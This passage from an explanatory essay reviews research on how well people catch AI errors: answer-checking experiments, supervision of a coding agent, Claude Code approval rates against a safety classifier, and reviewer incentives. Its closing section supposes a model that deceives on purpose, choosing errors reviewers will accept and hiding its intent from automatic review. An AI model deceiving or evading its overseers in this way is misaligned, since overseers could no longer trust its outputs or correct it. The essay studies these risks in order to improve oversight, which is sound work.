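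Participants with the guidelines got 73% of the questions right, and those without got 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers. They must have corrected some of its 12 wrong answers, but they rejected about as many correct ones. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting a benefit of about four questions in 48, so it may have missed a smaller one.

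After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Some took a lack of contrary evidence as support. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The guidelines were also poor. When GPT-4 got a question wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

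An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues had looked more promising, because people who talked to a language model did better than either unassisted people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6). They suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone, but its advantage shrinks as models get better at the questions people can already answer. The message counts do not prove that questioning the model was useless, since harder questions may have led to longer conversations.

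Showing reviewers both sides of a question may help them catch AI errors. In the longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people discussed difficult questions with a language model, and half first read arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments did better on questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone.

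These experiments used models from 2023 and judges without relevant expertise. None tested a debate in which the two sides respond to each other.

### Help that pulls people towards the model

Overall accuracy can hide a fall in the number of AI errors that people correct. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Some questions were about whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and others tested factual knowledge or reasoning.

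People answered alone or with one of two kinds of help. Some saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. Others worked through questions that Google's Gemini had split into parts and partly answered. The researchers took the most common answer among three people.

| Questions and type of help | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|
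| All questions, candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All questions, split into parts | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong, candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong, split into parts | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People who had help moved towards the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. On questions the models got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with split questions. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with split questions.

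Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the fall. They also classified questions by whether the model got them wrong when answering alone, but the help a person saw may have contained a different answer. People working alone saw no AI answer, so their figures are not catch rates. Even so, the falls are large and similar for both kinds of help, which makes it hard to assume that AI help is most useful when the model is wrong.

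The list of candidate answers often didn't help people notice a mistake. On one set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of the people who chose from the list chose the right one. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't simply following its ranking. Sonnet may have given more convincing reasons for the wrong answer.

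In an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers to 191 questions on which it was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right, but only a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into parts. This helped with looking up facts and understanding long stories, but failed on detecting deception. They suggest that the parts covered what a conversation was about, not whether the AI was being deceptive. The test included only about 30 deception questions, but it illustrates the general risk that a person can check every part correctly and still miss a problem visible only in the whole.

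### When two reviewers miss the same errors

An organisation with an unreliable reviewer may add a second one. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors and their misses have a correlation *φ*, the share that both miss is:

*m*² + *φ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, 9% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.09 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.7), or 19.5%.

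| Correlation between misses | Errors that both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.41 | 17.6% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 28% |

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's mistakes and a model's, and 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. These figures describe wrong answers to questions, so they are only a rough guide to how often reviewers miss the same AI errors. They suggest that a person can be a better second check on a model than another equally accurate model. That advantage shrinks if the person sees the model's suggestions first, because their mistakes then overlap more with the model's.

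When a person and a model disagree, someone also has to decide which is right. On 12.7% of all questions, unassisted people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried to make this choice using measures of confidence, in 260 combinations of datasets and methods. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

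### Supervising a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people supervising an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. Each person had six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), and the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

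In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the defect, because the balance should have been zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not have. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

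A visible failure may have made participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence about how fast attention fades. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare errors, because the agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks.

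### Approval rates are not catch rates

AI companies have records of how people supervise agents in ordinary use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

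An approval rate, like an override rate, doesn't show whether people objected to the right things. If nearly all requests are safe, a careful user should approve nearly all of them. The rate also omits actions that nobody reviewed. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions.

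Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to object. But a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers a different approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch errors either.

In a separate study, Anthropic measured a catch rate by paying 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew it was a study but not what it measured. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

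Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automatic classifier. The testers had none of their own code to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have differed from the others. Still, most people who approved a clearly dangerous command probably hadn't read it.

The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures also show how much a tester would have added to it:

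| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers added little because they caught so few dangerous commands of any kind, not because they and the classifier missed the same ones. The correlation between their misses was only about 0.09. To add much, a second reviewer has to be reasonably good as well as independent.

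### Paying people to look for rare errors

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that careful review becomes more expensive as AI improves. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they reason that checking takes effort and that reviewers have little to gain from it when the AI is nearly always right.

Suppose a careful check catches 70% of errors, and a reviewer would want at least $1 for the effort. Her employer pays a bonus for every output that is correct after review. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking raises her chance of a bonus by 3.5 percentage points (5% × 70%), so the bonus must be at least $29 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the bonus must be at least $286, and the employer would have to pay it for almost every output because almost all of them are correct.

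Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the cost of maintaining a given effort level grows at least as fast as one divided by the error rate. A more complicated formula may slow the increase, but as long as pay depends only on the accuracy of the final outputs, the cost has no upper limit as the error rate approaches zero.

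One proposed solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If the employer plants errors in 2% of outputs, a bonus of about $71 is enough to justify a check that costs the reviewer $1 of effort. The employer would pay an average of about $1 per output, however rare the AI's own errors become. This works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted errors, but the bonus gives them a reason to look for ways to do so.

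The proof does not apply if the employer keeps the AI's original drafts and pays for each real error corrected. At an error rate of 0.5%, the bonus would have to be $286, but the reviewer would earn it only about once every 286 outputs, so the average cost would again be $1 per output. However, someone would have to verify each correction, and few people would want to be paid so irregularly.

The theory also assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, but a doctor who fears harming a patient has another reason to check. Even a conscientious reviewer, however, may misjudge how much checking an AI needs. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it performs better than they do.

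#### When fewer errors outweigh worse reviewing

Better AI can make reviewers less effective and still leave fewer errors in the final work. Suppose a new system reduces the error rate from 5% to 0.5%, and the catch rate falls from 70% to 40% because reviewers pay less attention:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 40% |
| Errors caught per 10,000 outputs | 350 | 20 |
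| Errors missed per 10,000 outputs | 150 | 30 |
| Escape rate | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Even if reviewers of the new system caught nothing, its escape rate would be 0.5%, a third of the old system's. Knowledge at Wharton mentions that firms may prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Doing so would be a mistake in this example, and the recruiter experiment offered only weak support for the idea.

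If the organisation produced more than five times as many outputs with the new system, more errors would escape in total. The new system would also do more harm if the errors that escaped were, on average, more than five times as serious. A low escape rate is therefore less reassuring for an agent that can delete a company's data than for a system that drafts routine letters.

### Better tools, targeted review and trained overseers

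Optimists can reply that most of these experiments tested weak forms of oversight. Recchia and colleagues say their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Better tools could also make checking cheaper. In the bonus example, cutting the cost of a check from $1 to 10 cents would lower the bonus needed at an error rate of 0.5% from $286 back to $29. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results.

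Oversight tools have to help people find errors without persuading them that the AI is right. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which people were better at judging when to rely on an AI if they saw search results and evidence without its verdict. At Accenture, listing what ChatGPT had left out roughly tripled the share of omissions that people detected. These results suggest that tools should show reviewers facts they can check instead of another answer to accept or reject.

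Targeted review would let people concentrate on the cases where they are most useful. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people made less effort when the AI seemed confident. The paper recommends automating the cases where the AI is confident and sending the uncertain ones to people.

Targeted review depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. When Shi and colleagues compared a correct answer with a wrong one, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct answer about 73% of the time, and Gemini's about 68%. Chance would give 50%. Some confident wrong answers would therefore never reach a person. An organisation that adopts targeted review should still send people a random sample of the confident cases to find out how often these are wrong.

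Training may help too. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks, then saw how their programs had performed and fixed 51% in the next three. More of their checks were relevant to the task, though they did not check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or expecting a trap. Skill also seemed to matter, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. However, these groups had only seven and six people.

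These are good reasons to keep developing scalable oversight, but they don't yet justify relying on it. Training works best where experts can recognise the right answer and teach others to do so, but scalable oversight is most needed where experts can't.

### Accidental errors and deliberate ones

The field evidence so far comes from accidental errors and errors that researchers planted. In the paediatric discharge trial, a model misread abbreviations, and in Allegheny County a database returned zeros. Neither system was trying to mislead anyone. A system that misled people on purpose would choose errors that reviewers seemed likely to accept, so reviewers would probably catch a smaller share.

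The escape-rate calculation would then be much less useful, because its error rate and catch rate both come from ordinary work. A system that was honest on routine tasks and deceptive on a few important ones could have a low average escape rate and still cause great harm.

In its earlier article, Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes from those made by a model pursuing its own goal, and says it does not currently see the latter in practice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automatic review system should not be treated as protection against a model that is strategically hiding its intent.

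In laboratory tests, Shi and colleagues found that unassisted people were relatively often right about deceptive behaviour where a model was wrong, so human judgement may help detect it. But on one set of questions about lying, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate when they saw Sonnet's candidate answers. The tests used prepared questions with known answers, and participants were looking for deception.

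Recchia and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own aims may already be inclined to believe it, because the model has been right about so much else.
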